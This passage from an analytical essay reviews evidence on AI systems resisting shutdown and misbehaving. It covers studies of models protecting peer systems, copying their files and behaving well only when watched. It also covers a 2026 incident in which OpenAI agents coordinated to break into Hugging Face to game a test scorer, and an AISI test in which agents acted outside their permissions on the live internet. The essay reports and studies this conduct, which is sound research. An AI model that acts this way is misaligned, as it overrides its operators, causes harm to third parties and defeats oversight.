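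The standard argument doesn't obviously predict this unwanted behaviour. Protecting another system could be instrumentally useful if that system would help later, but many of the tasks gave the model no later project. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested other explanations, including patterns that models learned from human writing and a general aversion to harming others.

The replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* supports those explanations. It repeated the tests on five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the other AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Four models showed no significant difference between how much they protected people and how much they protected AI systems. An aversion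 to harming anyone explains this more simply than self-preservation or loyalty among machines.

The same behaviour became less common in larger Qwen models, though not at every step up in size. In an OLMo-3-7B model, its total rate, which combines four kinds of misconduct, hardly changed over training. It was 16.3 points after training on example answers, 17.5 after training on paired answers and 15.1 in the final version. But copying another system's files to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Alparslan and colleagues studied a related OLMo model and found a large fall in instrumental behaviour. So even within one family of models, the apparent effect of training depends on which behaviour researchers measure.

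### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the intrusion as a coordinated hack lasting several days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in unsanctioned communication between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

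METR interprets the agents' behaviour as an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt describes a wider effort to get the scorer to accept cheating. This behaviour fits the idea that a system will use unauthorised means to achieve a goal. It also resembles what Cohen and colleagues argue an advanced agent has a reason to do, which is to investigate where its reward comes from and take control of it. It is less relevant to the shutdown theorems, since the agents' reported aim was a better score, not survival.

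Reward for finishing tasks also explains the incident. If training had rewarded agents for getting solutions past an automatic scorer, it could have strengthened their tendency to get round scorers, whether or not they compared plans. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to give similar agents other goals in the same environment and see whether they still broke in. The number of agents in the incident doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because all the agents were working on the same test.

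The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one cyber security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American reports that seven models took part, that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that it found no evidence of harm to anyone.

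Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the ten runs where a model acted outside its permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run with some of its safeguards switched off. The other five models never acted outside their permissions, so the overall rate of 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, is a poor guide to how any particular model behaves. If each of the seven models had the same number of runs, Mythos 5 would have acted outside its permissions in about nine of its 17 runs. That equal division is an assumption, and estimating a particular model's rate requires knowing how many runs it had.

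### What a single case establishes

One case is enough to prove that something exists. If a system has broken into a company against its operators' wishes, nobody needs a theorem to show that such a system is possible or that somebody will build one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were able to do this, and they did it in conditions they encountered. Whether they count as dangerous then depends on whether such a break-in is serious harm, and many people would say it is. The AISI incident is a weaker case because nobody appears to have been harmed.

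A case of misbehaviour doesn't by itself show what caused it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to its origins. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions include whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Investigators also can't rely on the agents' own records alone, because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze.

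The case also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. About 58% of the agents took part in the attack, but this was a hacking test, and the same share might not do so in ordinary use. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. For estimating a rate, the attack may therefore count as little more than a single observation.

Such behaviour also doesn't show that it will grow to a catastrophic scale. Thorstad says few people would dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future models probably will too unless developers intervene. People do dispute whether systems would resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would badly serve many goals. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to beat a scorer, and their behaviour doesn't show what they would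 have done if beating it had required killing someone. METR lists whether agents would be willing to do something more severe as a question for future investigations.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay that one of the investigators published in Planned Obsolescence, takes a more alarmed view. It calls the attack "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one. This is a reasonable judgement about preparation, because a developer that failed to stop hundreds of agents over several days might also fail to stop agents with a worse aim. Whether it is right as a forecast depends on how the aims and abilities of future systems change.

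### The trend that would decide

A growing list of incidents would not show that AI systems were becoming more inclined to cause harm. The number that people hear about is roughly

reported incidents = opportunities × rate of harmful action × share that people detect

If the number of opportunities grows tenfold while the rate of incidents per opportunity halves, and people detect the same share, reported incidents will rise fivefold. Better monitoring alone could also raise the number of reports, and systems becoming better at avoiding detection could lower it.

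Researchers would therefore need to measure the rate by dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of similar opportunities. They would need to give successive models the same kinds of task, with the same permissions and instructions, and apply the same definition of harm. They would also need to retest older models whenever they changed the tests, and keep the tests out of training data. The test by Migliarini and colleagues holds most of these conditions fixed, and its results for successive chat versions of GPT-5 were 32%, 20% and 61%. Three results that fall and then rise don't establish a trend, particularly in harmful action, since the test measures advice.

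Researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful runs from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. For a company that runs a million sessions a day, that rise would mean 20,000 harmful sessions a day instead of 10,000 if those sessions resembled the tests, so the difference would matter even if a small study couldn't detect it.

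The cause of harmful action matters as well as its rate. If D rose from one model to the next across unrelated goals, even with clear instructions, unfamiliar obstacles and no dramatic story, that would be good evidence that systems were coming to fit the theorems' assumptions. If clear instructions kept eliminating resistance, it would remain a control problem that better instructions could reduce. A rising rate of harmful action would be worrying even if D stayed near zero, but the theorems would not explain it.
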